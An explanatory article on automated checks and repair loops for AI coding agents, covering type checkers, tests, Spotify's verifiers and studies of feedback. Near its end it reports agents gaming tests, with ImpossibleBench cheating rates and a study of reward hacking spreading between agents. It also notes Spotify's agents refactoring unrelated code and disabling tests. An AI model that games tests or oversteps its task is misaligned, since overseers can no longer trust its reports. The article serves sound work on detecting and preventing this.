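# Backpressure on AI-generated code: automated checks, review and human direction

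## What is backpressure on AI-generated code?

Backpressure on AI-generated code is feedback that stops a coding agent's work, or returns it for repair, until the work passes a stated check. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results in a loop. Programmers took the word from server engineering in 2025, as agents began to write code faster than people could read it. Most of the checks predate coding agents. Software teams have used compilers and tests for decades, but the results now go straight to the agent, which repairs its work before a person looks at it.

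Without that arrangement, a person has to find every fault and report it back. In *backpressure is all you need*, Lucas Costa (2026) criticises two obvious ways to work with an agent. If a developer lets the agent run unattended, colleagues receive more changes than they can review and start to merge code they do not understand. Inspecting every small step is safer but so slow that there is little point in delegating. Some teams add a second AI to review the first one's code, then copy its comments back to the first by hand, which Costa says makes the programmer "an expensive clipboard".

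### The agent and its checks

The core of a coding agent is small. Geoffrey Huntley, in the podcast *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop* (2026), puts it at about 300 lines of code, consisting of a loop and tools to read files, edit files, run shell commands and search. The model only produces text. The harness is everything around the model that shapes its work: instructions, tools, checks and the loop that runs them. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the model chooses a step, such as running the tests, and the harness carries it out. The output, say "2 failed, 14 passed", then becomes part of the model's next input. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these tools, says agents are so much more useful than models that only print code because agents can run it.

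An agent's finished work usually becomes a pull request, a set of proposed code changes submitted for checking and merging into a project. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes, then decides whether to accept them. Willison wrote in late 2026 that most changes to his own projects now arrive as pull requests that an agent opened for him.

Several tools can supply feedback before that point. A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker verifies, without running the program, that each value is of a kind the code receiving it can accept; in many languages the compiler does this too. A linter searches the source for patterns the project has ruled out, such as functions above a certain length. An automated test runs part of the program and compares the outcome with the expected one. A continuous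 integration service runs all of these on a clean machine whenever someone proposes or merges a change.

### One cycle, step by step

Costa explains the idea with a type error, and a version of that error shows the whole cycle. Suppose a web page needs a sign-up form. The form's code expects a function under the name `onSubmit`, to run when a visitor presses the button. The agent writes the first of these lines, where the second is correct:

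```
<SignupForm onSubmit="saveUser" />
<SignupForm onSubmit={saveUser} />
```

The first line passes the function's name as text instead of the function itself. Plain JavaScript accepts this, and the error appears only when somebody clicks the button and the browser reports that `props.onSubmit is not a function`. To catch it earlier, a reviewer would have to trace the value through the code by eye.

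In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, the harness can run a type checker straight after the edit. The checker exits with an error that gives the file, the line and a message such as `Type 'string' is not assignable to type '() => void'`. The harness adds this error to the model's input. The model then replaces the string with the function itself, and the harness runs the checker again. This time the code passes, and the harness moves on to the tests without a person having had to read anything.

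If the agent had passed `deleteUser`, the type checker would have accepted it, because `deleteUser` is also a function. A test that submits the form and then looks for the new user in the database would catch the mistake, if someone had written one.

### The server meaning, and how far it carries over

In a server, backpressure is a signal about load. When one component produces requests faster than another can handle them, the queue between them fills. The Reactive Manifesto's *Glossary* says the overloaded component should signal its condition to the components upstream so that they send less, rather than crash or drop messages at random. The signal is only about the number of requests, all of which may be good.

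dasith.me's *Manufacturing Backpressure in Coding Agent Harnesses* (2026) maps this onto agents: the agent is the fast producer, unverified code fills the queue, and checking is the slow consumer. The comparison holds to this extent: if the agent must pass a check before it goes on, its progress cannot outrun the checking. The post also points out a difference. Server engineers hope to see backpressure rarely, because each delayed request is something that a user wanted. An agent's first draft may be wrong, and the cost of repair grows with everything that the agent builds on top of it, so here some delay is worth having.

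*Lean, not backpressure*, a reply to Costa, argues that the word is a mistake because backpressure signals a producer to slow down, while these checks signal it to do something differently. The reply instead compares the checks to lean manufacturing, where a worker handles one piece at a time so that the next station can reject a faulty piece early, machines stop themselves when they detect a fault, and some processes can only produce parts of the right shape.

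The objection is right about the information a failing test provides. The type error above identifies a mistake in the code but doesn't show how many pull requests are already waiting for review. An agent that fixes its mistakes quickly may fill that queue sooner. A limit on open work, such as a rule that the agent may not open a fourth pull request while three await review, is backpressure in the original sense. It slows the agent without giving it any information about its code.

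The pressure metaphor still partly fits, though, if we use the distinction a dasith.me post draws between a sensor and a gate. A sensor acts after the agent writes and reports what is wrong. A gate is a separate rule that acts on the sensor's reading, such as forbidding the agent to commit its changes or declare the task done while the tests fail. If the agent can read a failed test and carry on regardless, it is under no pressure. The post advises teams to add sensors freely but to put gates behind them only once they trust the readings, since everyone learns to bypass a gate that relies on an erratic sensor.

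### Where the coding usage came from

The usage grew up around a technique that Huntley named Ralph, after Ralph Wiggum of *The Simpsons*, because it was dumb, lovable and never gave up. Dex Horthy (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, recalls Huntley demonstrating it at a meetup on 19 June 2025 and publishing it in July. Huntley's post, *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (2025), gives it in one line of shell script:

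```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line feeds a file of instructions to an agent, waits for the agent to finish, and repeats indefinitely. Each pass begins with a fresh context window, the limited amount of text a model can work from at once. The agent reads the specifications and a to-do list, picks the item it ranks most important, implements it, runs the tests for that piece of code and commits the result. Huntley insists on one item per pass because, in his experience, results get worse as the window fills. He used this loop to build Cursed, a programming language he launched that September.

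The post separates generating code, which Huntley considers cheap, from "phase two: backpressure", where he thinks the engineering now is. Anything that rejects invalid code can provide backpressure, including a type system, a test or a security scanner, but it has to be quick. Huntley chose the language Rust for its strict compiler, but Rust builds are slow, and because models seldom get Rust right at the first attempt, the agent has to wait through several of them. The post also uses the word in its older sense. Huntley lets hundreds of subagents, helpers that the main agent starts, search and write files in parallel, but he allows only one to run the build and tests, because hundreds doing so at once would cause the wrong kind of back pressure.

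Some mornings he woke to a codebase that did not compile and that the loop could not repair. He then had to either discard the work or write new prompts to rescue it. He would not use Ralph on an existing codebase, and he calls the claim that Ralph needs no engineer "horseshit".

It is uncertain whether the word "backpressure" appeared in the July version of Huntley's post, because he has since revised it to comment on a Ralph plugin that Anthropic released in December 2025. The term was in use by October 2025, when Huntley appeared on a podcast from BAML, which makes a programming language for AI applications. BAML's notes to that episode, *Ralph Wiggum under the hood*, list tests, types and builds as back pressure and call it the loop's "governor". They advise against using the loop where feedback is weak or where a person must review each step for liability reasons. In December, Horthy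 (2025) used the word in the title of *Context-Efficient Backpressure for Coding Agents* without defining it.

Moss Ebeling devoted a post to the idea in January 2026, "Don't waste your back pressure". Ebeling argues that the projects that got agents through longer tasks were those that set up automated feedback on quality and correctness, and that engineers can delegate more as this feedback improves. Some reposts credit the piece to Huntley, understandably, since Huntley's *don’t waste your back pressure* has the same title and is mostly an excerpt and a link. Huntley writes there that the idea came from a conversation between them and that "Moss translated it into words". Conffab's *Don’t waste your back pressure* (2026), a short notice of the piece, also names Ebeling as its author, while dasith.me lists a "Moss Banay".

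By April, the idea had appeared in corporate advice. Thoughtworks' *Feedback sensors for coding agents* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's regular survey of techniques, calls such checks "a form of feedback backpressure" and places them in the "Trial" category, one step below full adoption. It recommends running them during the coding session, so that the code passes before the agent commits it.

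People who use the term "backpressure" disagree on how much human attention it should replace. Thoughtworks wants to reduce reviewers' workload. Addy Osmani's *Agentic Code Quality* proposes involving people only when the automated guardrails break. By January 2026, Huntley had gone further. He told his interviewers that he no longer reviews the code and that his agents push changes straight to the main branch, with deployment following in under 30 seconds.

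### Guides, sensors and what they regulate

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler, also of Thoughtworks, developed the practice into a scheme that sorts controls by when they act. A guide, such as an instruction file, acts before the agent writes code and makes a good first attempt more likely. A sensor acts afterwards. An agent needs both, because with only sensors it keeps repeating the same mistakes, and with only guides it follows rules that nobody has tested. Böckeler also separates "computational" controls, which are deterministic and executed by ordinary software, from "inferential" controls, which depend on a language model's interpretation.

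| | Deterministic | Model-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guide | A script that applies a standard code transformation | A file of coding conventions |
| Sensor | A type checker, a linter, a test of module boundaries | A review by a second model |

Deterministic sensors finish in seconds or less and use little enough compute to run on every change. A model-based reviewer uses more compute and may give different answers about the same code, but it can detect that two differently written functions do the same job. The person watches for recurring problems and improves the guides and sensors until those problems stop.

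How well this works depends on what the team is trying to regulate. Böckeler finds maintainability the easiest because linters and similar existing tools reliably detect duplicate code, missing test coverage and breaches of module structure. Her follow-up, *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), describes rebuilding an internal dashboard with agents and adding rules about which folders could import code from which. The agent broke the rules a handful of times and used the error messages to correct itself. Böckeler's scheme also covers architecture, meaning qualities of the running system such as speed and security. For performance, a team can write its requirements into a guide and use performance tests as the sensor.

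Böckeler calls behaviour, meaning whether the application does what its users need, "the elephant in the room". People who give their agents a lot of freedom usually supply a specification, let the agent write both the code and the tests, check that the tests pass and cover most of the program, and try the result by hand. In April 2026 Böckeler judged that this put too much faith in the agent's own tests. An agent that misreads the request can write the same mistake into both the code and the test, and the test will pass. Some of Böckeler's colleagues get good results by comparing output with examples that a person has approved, but this method doesn't suit every area.

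Even with better tests, no sensor can establish that code is correct if nobody has said clearly what correct means. Huntley ran into this with Cursed. His specification for the lexer, the part of a compiler that splits source text into words and symbols, defined one keyword twice, for two opposing purposes. The loop kept building from it for a month before he noticed.

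## How does an agent use failed checks to correct its code?

The repair cycle in the sign-up form example continues until the code passes the checks or the agent reaches a limit on rounds or tokens. How well the cycle works depends on which faults the checks can detect, how soon they report them, and whether the agent can act on the reports.

### What each check detects and when to run it

No single check covers much, so teams combine several. The costs below are typical, but they vary a great deal between projects.

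| Check | Detects | Misses | Cost | When to run it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type checker | Values of the wrong kind, misspelt names, missing arguments | Wrong logic with the right types | Seconds | During editing |
| Linter or security scanner | Code that matches a known bad pattern | Any fault without a rule | Seconds to minutes | During editing or before a commit |
| Build | Missing files and dependencies, code that does not compile | Faults that appear only when the program runs | Seconds to many minutes | Before a commit |
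| Automated tests | Results that differ from the expected ones | Behaviour that no test exercises | Seconds for one test, sometimes hours for all | Relevant tests during editing, all of them before merge |
| Browser check | Buttons that do nothing, pages that differ from the design | Faults that never reach the screen | A running application, and tokens for each screenshot | Before a commit that changes the interface |
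| Runtime logs | Crashes, timeouts and slow requests | Wrong results that raise no error | A running system with realistic use | During debugging, then on a schedule after release |

*LLMLOOP* (2026), a system that generates Java code, runs its checks in a fixed order. It compiles the code, runs the tests it received, applies a static analyser, and then moves on to tests that the model wrote itself. Compiling comes first because tests cannot run on code that does not compile. The last step is mutation analysis, which puts small deliberate errors into the program and counts how many make a test fail. The tests must run again for each error, so on a large project mutation analysis suits a nightly schedule better than an editing session.

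A language server, the background program that underlines mistakes in a code editor, finds type errors within moments of an edit. The harness in *openJiuwen* (2026) automatically adds these errors to the model's input after relevant changes. But it makes sense to leave whole-project checks until the agent considers a step finished. If the agent renames a function in one file, for example, the type checker will report every caller in other files until the agent has updated those too.

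Some faults appear only later. Continuous integration runs on a clean machine, so it can detect a dependency that exists only in the agent's environment, or a conflict with changes other people merged in the meantime. Scans for vulnerable dependencies need to run on a schedule, because somebody may discover a flaw in a library long after the project adopted it.

In a guide for engineers who use its Claude agent, Anthropic recommends running every check that can run early before a person sees the work. If the first feedback comes from continuous integration minutes later, or from a tester days later, someone has to check all of the agent's output and becomes the bottleneck.

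### What the agent reads after a failure

A full test run can print thousands of lines, most of them about tests that passed. All of this takes up room in the context window that the agent needs for the specification and the code. A harness can cut the output down to the failure, its location and, where the team knows the usual remedy, an instruction for the repair. For a linter rule against unsafe database queries, the whole message might be:

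```
users.py:48  SQL query assembled from user input
Fix: pass the value as a parameter, as get_user() does.
```

The linter supplies the first line. The team writes the second line once, when it adds the rule, and every agent that breaks the rule then receives it. The second line also directs the agent to the project's own approach. Without that instruction, an agent might try to strip dangerous characters from the input, which could clear the linter error but leave the query unsafe.

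*openJiuwen* shortens its messages by ranking errors, removing duplicates, and limiting the number of errors per file and in total. Experiments on message format suggest that precise locations matter a good deal. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code. In one of these studies, an older model, CodeLlama-70B, tried to speed up programs. Its programs became 51.9% slower when it received only the total time and memory, but 9.6% faster when it received a profile of each line.

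Rewriting a tool's output in friendlier language seems to matter less. In another study that Kadam reviews, a model's plain-language version of security reports improved results by only 1% to 2%. In a third, raw output from the scanner CodeQL helped every model, while explanations from a stronger model helped mainly models already good at following instructions. These experiments did not test repair instructions that a team had written for its own rules. The evidence for those comes from practice, as in the Thoughtworks dashboard project, where an agent used such instructions to fix its own violations of module rules.

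### Spotify's verifiers

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, a series of engineering posts whose third part dates from December 2025, describes a system that changes code across thousands of software components without direct supervision. Spotify worried about three kinds of failure. An agent that produces no pull request is a minor annoyance, since someone can make the change by hand. A pull request that fails in continuous integration is worse, because an engineer must decide whether to rescue half-broken code. Spotify considers the most serious failure to be a pull request that passes but does the wrong thing, because such errors are hard to spot in review across so many components.

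To prevent pull requests that fail or do the wrong thing, Spotify built a set of verifiers, small programs that format, build and test the code. The agent has a single tool for verifying its work and does not know what lies behind it. Suppose it is editing a Java component:

1. The agent calls the verification tool.
2. The harness finds a file named `pom.xml` at the root of the code, which marks a project that uses the build tool Maven, and so activates the Maven verifier.
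3. The verifier runs the build and tests, then uses text patterns to extract the relevant error messages.
4. The agent receives those errors, or a very short success message, and continues.

The agent therefore doesn't use context to work out which build system a component uses or how to read its output. It can call the tool at any time, but it cannot skip the final check. When it tries to finish, a stop hook (a script that runs at the end of an agent's session) starts all the relevant verifiers. If any verifier fails, the system does not open a pull request, and the user gets an error message.

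Code that passed the checks could still contain changes nobody had asked for, as when some agents refactored unrelated code or disabled unreliable tests. Spotify added a second model as a judge, which compares the finished change with the original prompt after the other verifiers have run. Over thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter of the changes, and the agent corrected itself in half of those cases.

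These figures describe how often the judge intervened, but Spotify had not yet evaluated its accuracy. The rejections may include good changes, and nobody had counted the bad ones it let through. Spotify also reports that agents without these loops often produce code that does not work, but gives no failure rate with or without them. At that point the verifiers ran only on Linux machines with x86 processors, which excluded iOS applications. Spotify planned to let the agent respond to failures in continuous integration but had not yet done so.

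Unlike Spotify's system, Anthropic's guide shows the agent the build commands. The engineer wraps each check in one command, such as `make test`, and lists it in the agent's instruction file with an example of healthy output. This is probably easier for someone working on one project than for Spotify, which had to support thousands of components that build in different ways.

In the guide's workflow for fixing bugs, the agent first writes a test that reproduces the bug and confirms that the test fails for the expected reason. The engineer commits the test, and a hook then blocks the agent from editing it during the repair. For user interfaces, the agent takes a screenshot, compares it with the design and adjusts the page, usually for two or three rounds.

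### An example with 100 changes

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 40 are faulty. The checks expose 28 of the faulty changes, and the agent repairs 25 of them. Fifteen faulty changes remain. Three still fail a check, so a gate can block them, but the other 12 pass every check.

A reviewer would then receive 97 changes that pass every check: 60 that were right from the start, 25 that the agent repaired and the 12 faulty ones. Without the repairs, 72 changes would have passed. The repairs lower the faulty share from one in six to about one in eight by adding good changes, without removing any of the 12 faulty ones.

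A better repairer could fix at most three more changes. If the team instead added checks that exposed six of the 12 hidden faults, and the agent repaired the same proportion of detected faults as before, about ten faulty changes would remain instead of 15. The loop removes only faults that its checks can detect. The example assumes that checks never raise false alarms and repairs never break anything else, but both sometimes happen.

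### Measurements of feedback

In an early study, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 debug their own programs. They found that the gains were often modest, and sometimes absent, after accounting for the computation used by the extra attempts. Feedback from a stronger model led to much larger gains, which suggests that the models were poor at explaining what was wrong with their own code.

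Later loops used feedback from software instead. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), Blyth, Licorish and colleagues gave GPT-4o the findings from the security scanner Bandit and the linter Pylint. According to Kadam's review, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45% to 13% over ten rounds, while the share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%.

Kadam then tested a similar loop on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. In each round the model received up to three findings, and the harness kept a revision only if it passed the public tests and reduced the number of findings. Kadam compared the loop with best-of-four sampling, in which the model writes four separate solutions and software picks the one with the fewest findings among those that pass the public tests. Both methods used four calls to the model, so any advantage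 for the loop could not be due to more attempts.

The loop removed 61% to 65% of the analyser's findings in code from a single attempt. For Opus 5.5, maintainability issues fell from 21.4 to 7.8 per thousand lines, compared with 15.3 for best-of-four. Other measures of quality did not show the same advantage. Code complexity hardly differed between the two methods, and a model that rated readability and maintainability preferred the best-of-four code for all four models tested.

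Analyser feedback could also make the code less correct. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 repository-level tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 75% in a single run and 66% with analyser feedback between runs. Scores on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, fell for three of the four models, although those problems were probably in the models' training data and no such loss appeared on newer programming contests. A likely explanation for the losses is that the public tests covered only part of the required behaviour, so an edit that fixed a linter warning could break untested behaviour and still pass.

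#### Types during generation

A harness normally runs the type checker on code that the model has already written. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks types while the model is writing. The model produces code in small pieces called tokens, and before accepting each one, the software tests whether the program so far, plus that token, could still be completed without a type error. If not, the software rejects the token and the model picks another.

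In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. The obvious continuation, a comma and a second argument, would cause a type error, so the software rules it out and the model writes `.toString()` instead. An ordinary type checker cannot do this because it would reject almost any unfinished program.

Mündler and colleagues tested their method with six open-weight models on short TypeScript problems. It reduced compilation errors by more than half, and generation took about 39% to 52% longer. When models wrote programs from scratch, the number of correct programs rose by only 3.5%, since most programs already compiled and a program with valid types can still compute the wrong answer. When models repaired programs that did not compile, the gain was 37%. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, so a team that uses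 a closed model generally cannot add it.

#### Tests as feedback

Claims about test-driven agents often combine the effects of giving an agent tests, having it write tests first, and returning failures to it. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring these effects separately. An agent that does better with tests in its prompt may have understood the task better rather than learned from failures.

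*BackendForge* (2026) gives a fairly clean measure of the effect of telling an agent whether its code passes. In it, agents build server software that must pass hidden tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved two of 56 tasks. When it could also ask during development whether its work passed, without seeing the tests or their inputs, it solved those two and five more, leaving 49 unsolved.

Some agents must build the checks themselves. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026), agents received written requirements for device controllers and could write tests and run their code on a simulated chip before submitting it once. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 14 of 15 runs and averaged fewer than three rounds of its own tests. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B ran its tests about 38 times per attempt but succeeded only twice, so extra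 rounds did not make up for a weaker model.

The simplest of these tasks shows how such tests can miss errors. A controller must switch a pump on when a tank's level falls below 30, switch it off when the level rises above 80, and leave it as it was in between. An agent may test levels of 20 and 90, see both pass, and submit a controller that always switches the pump off at 50, even when it should stay on. The paper calls such misleading passes "false greens".

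A check can also fail good code. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), one agent developed web applications while a model tested them. With Qwen3.5 as the tester, wrong and repetitive verdicts led the developer agent to make needless repairs, and working features alternated between pass and fail. The agent used up its feedback budget before it got to the real defects.

### Revision without a check

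*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models revise code with and without feedback, using problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. Models started from existing programs and revised them up to eight times. In one condition, the model saw only its previous code. In another, it received a verdict and a diagnosis from Arbiter, a separate model that Deng and colleagues had trained to test programs and find faults, and revision stopped once Arbiter predicted that the program was correct.

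| Average score out of 100 on the easier problems | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting programs | 69.5 | 73.8 |
| After eight revisions without feedback | 52.4 | 88.1 |
| With Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 95.6 | 93.3 |

Qwen's programs got worse without feedback, but the best of its eight revisions scored 93.6 on average. The model had often written a good program and then made it worse because it had no signal to stop. GPT-OSS improved even without feedback, so revising this way is not always harmful. Arbiter used extra computing power, and its verdicts were right only about 87% of the time. On the hardest problems, it raised Qwen's score only from 9.5 to 12.3.

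Repeated revision can also introduce security vulnerabilities, which tests are less likely to reveal. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of prompt, with no tool output between rounds. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Because none had been found in the original programs, that increase is presumably measured from an early revision.

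Requests for new features produced 158 vulnerabilities, requests for speed produced 124, and requests to improve security still produced 38. In one chain of requests for speed, the model removed a memory function's bounds checks in the first round. By the seventh, it had written its own memory pool, which could use memory after releasing it. The experiment had no group that received scanner results, so it cannot show how much they would have helped.

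Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*. They first confirmed the problem with GPT-4o, finding that 43.7% of its programs had more vulnerabilities after ten revisions than at the start. They then tried several guards with a smaller model, GPT-5-Nano. A static scanner counted serious known vulnerabilities, and a second model looked for latent weaknesses that match no scanner rule, such as missing input checks.

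| Guard | Programs with more serious scanner findings | Programs with more latent weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Must pass the scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Must pass the tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Must pass both | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% |

The scanner gate eliminated the faults that the scanner could detect but did not reduce the others. In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated user input. The scanner did not flag the deletion because the database queries were still in a safe form.

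Chen and colleagues suggest that the gate made matters worse because clean scans led the model to make larger rewrites. Their data give this little support, since the model changed almost exactly as many lines with the scanner gate as with no guard. The increase itself comes from one small model and was judged by another model, so it is weak evidence that scanning does harm. There is much stronger evidence that code can pass a scan and still be missing defences.

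The full system first marks the code that protects the program, such as validation functions and permission checks. It rejects any revision that removes a critical part of that code, fails a test, adds scanner findings or changes too many lines. It also turns past rejections into advice for the next attempt. These protections reduced the share of requested revisions completed to 77%, compared with 100% for the unguarded model.

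Scanner-guided repair looks better when the task is to fix what the scanner reports. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied 5,968 attempts to write and repair Terraform code, which describes cloud infrastructure. After each version, the models received errors from a security scanner. The share of security checks that passed rose from 73% to 83%, if we count the best version so far.

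Individual repairs sometimes undid earlier ones. In 13.8% of attempts, a security check failed after having passed earlier. Much of this figure reflects the counting method, because one check can apply to several storage buckets and fail for only one of them. When Agyekum and Santos counted only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the figure was 3.3%, though this stricter method misses some real regressions. Most regressions came with large restructurings of the code.

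The average pass rate peaked at 83.4% after the fourth repair and fell to 82.6% after the fifth. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third repair. A harness can also save each version with its check results and return the best one instead of the last.

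## How far can tests and proofs be trusted?

A repair loop removes only the faults that its checks detect, so its usefulness depends on how reliably a pass indicates correct code. Faulty code can pass its tests because nobody wrote a test for some requirement, because the tests repeat the agent's misreading of the request, or because the agent made them pass without doing the work (test gaming). Fixing one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

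### Requirements that no test covers

Suppose a web shop offers a 10% discount code. The agent tests that the code reduces a €100 order to €90, and the test passes. Nobody tests whether a customer can enter the code twice, because everyone at the shop assumes customers can't.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bug" for a flaw that makes software break an implicit rule like this one. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. For example, a shop's software doesn't crash when it grants a discount twice. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

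Test coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, does not reveal this problem either. The agent never wrote the code that would refuse a second use, so the coverage tool cannot count it as untested. Someone has to state the rule before a test can check it. Some requirements are hard to express as tests, which is one reason maintainers turn down code that passes.

### Tests that repeat the agent's mistake

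Now suppose the shop's specification reads: "Orders of €50 or more ship free. Otherwise delivery costs €5." The agent takes this to mean orders over €50, and writes both the function and its test accordingly:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5

def test_delivery_fee():
    assert delivery_fee(49) == 5
    assert delivery_fee(50) == 5
    assert delivery_fee(51) == 0
```

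The test passes and exercises both outcomes of the function, so coverage is complete, but a customer who spends exactly €50 still pays €5 too much. The middle assertion is worse than having none there, because the test will fail when someone corrects the function, and an agent told to keep the tests passing may then restore the bug.

A second agent that writes tests from the specification, without seeing the code, may avoid the mistake, or it may misread the same sentence in the same way. Having another model review the tests seems to help only partly. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Like tests, these specifications separate right outputs from wrong ones. Some accepted wrong outputs, some rejected correct ones, and some left out assumptions about the input. Models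 acting as judges missed a quarter of those failures.

### Measuring tests by planting faults

Mutation testing plants small faults in code, such as `>=` in place of `>`, and measures how many of them a set of tests catches. It is the last step in LLMLOOP's sequence of checks.

Some of these changes make no difference to what the program does. If order totals are always whole euros, for instance, replacing `total > 50` with `total >= 51` leaves every fee as it was. No test could catch such an equivalent fault, so the score leaves it out:

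mutation score = faults caught ÷ (faults planted − equivalent faults)

If a tool plants 200 faults, 10 of which are equivalent, and the tests catch 133, the score is 133 ÷ 190 = 0.70. Counting the equivalent faults would lower the score to 0.665, even though the tests are no weaker. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent fault, so someone has to judge the doubtful ones.

The other 57 faults matter more than the score. Each is a specific way to break the program without failing a test, and the harness can give the agent the list so it can write tests that catch them. But the agent needs an expected answer for each new test, and if it takes that answer from the existing code, it will preserve any mistake already there.

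Replacing `>` with `>=` in the delivery function would fix the bug, but it makes the middle assertion fail, so the tool counts the change as a caught fault. The three assertions catch every obvious change to that line. A high mutation score means that the tests detect changes to the program's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right.

### Getting the right answer from elsewhere

Tests can catch a misreading only if the expected answers come from someone who doesn't share it. The simplest way to do this is with approved example outputs. A person at the shop writes down that a €49 order has a €5 fee and a €50 order has none, and the harness compares the program's results with the list. This suits invoices, reports and other output that a person can judge by looking. But the check covers only the examples on the list, and someone who has to approve hundreds will probably stop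 reading closely.

A property-based test replaces single examples with a rule, which software then tries on many generated inputs:

```
for total in generated_totals(minimum=50):
    assert delivery_fee(total) == 0
```

A random sample of amounts might never include exactly 50, so tools for this kind of testing usually try the ends of the range as well. The choice of rule matters more, because the faulty function also satisfies a sensible rule like "delivery never costs more for a larger order."

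Held-out tests are tests that the agent cannot see while it works, so it cannot fit its code to their particular inputs. Ideally, someone writes them from the specification alone, and the harness runs them once the agent has finished. They protect less well each time the harness returns detailed failures, because the agent gradually learns what the tests contain. A team that wants a trustworthy final check therefore has to keep some tests back until the end. Held-out tests can also reject good code, for example by requiring an error message with exact wording that the specification never gave.

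Protecting the test files, as Anthropic's bug-fixing workflow does, is a narrower measure that doesn't correct tests that were wrong to begin with.

| Remedy | Missing requirement | Agent's misreading | Test gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved outputs | Covers only the listed examples | Catches it if the examples include the disputed case | Little help if the agent can see them |
| Property-based tests | Try inputs nobody listed, but only against stated rules | Catch it if the rule comes from the specification | Harder to game, since the inputs vary |
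| Held-out tests | Catch it if their writer thought of it | Catch it if their writer read the request correctly | Prevent most of it |
| Protected test files | No help | No help | Prevent edits to the tests only |
| Mutation testing | Finds code without good tests, but not missing code | No help | No help |

### How often agents game tests

Gaming is hard to count in ordinary work because code that games a test may look much like clumsy code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that honest code cannot pass. The researchers took problems from two established benchmarks, one of short programming exercises and one of repairs to real repositories, and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. They told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore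 meant that the agent had cheated.

On the repository tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one test had a wrong expected value. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%. On the short exercises with one wrong value, GPT-5 cheated in only 2.9% of cases. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

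These models date from 2025, and the rates have probably changed since. The more lasting result is how much they depended on the harness and the prompt:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Cost or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the agent to stop and report flawed tests, instead of to pass them all | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on short exercises; o3 fell from over 85% to 33% | Much smaller effect on repository tasks |
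| Letting the agent hand the task to a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% on repository tasks; o3 fell from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Hiding the tests | Fell almost to zero | Lower scores on ordinary tasks |
| Making the tests read-only | Prevented edits to the tests | Other forms of gaming remained |
| Allowing repeated submissions, with feedback on failures | Rose from 33% to 38% on average | Raised success on ordinary repository tasks from 80% to 83% |

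The last row is directly relevant to backpressure. Returning failures to the agent helps it solve sound tasks, but also gives it more chances to cheat when a test is wrong. An agent that can only continue or fail then has no honest way to finish, so a harness with strict gates should also let the agent report a faulty gate.

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude models check the records of agents' work for cheating. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the short exercises, but only 42% to 65% on the repository tasks, which are closer to what a team would want to monitor.

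#### When agents see each other's work

Newer experiments have tested agents working in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent was given a programming problem with one faulty test and told not to game it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

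When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a file listing each teammate's previous code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, even though the shared file was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone who received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams who did not receive it. Many harnesses give their agents much the same rule by defining a task as finished when its tests pass.

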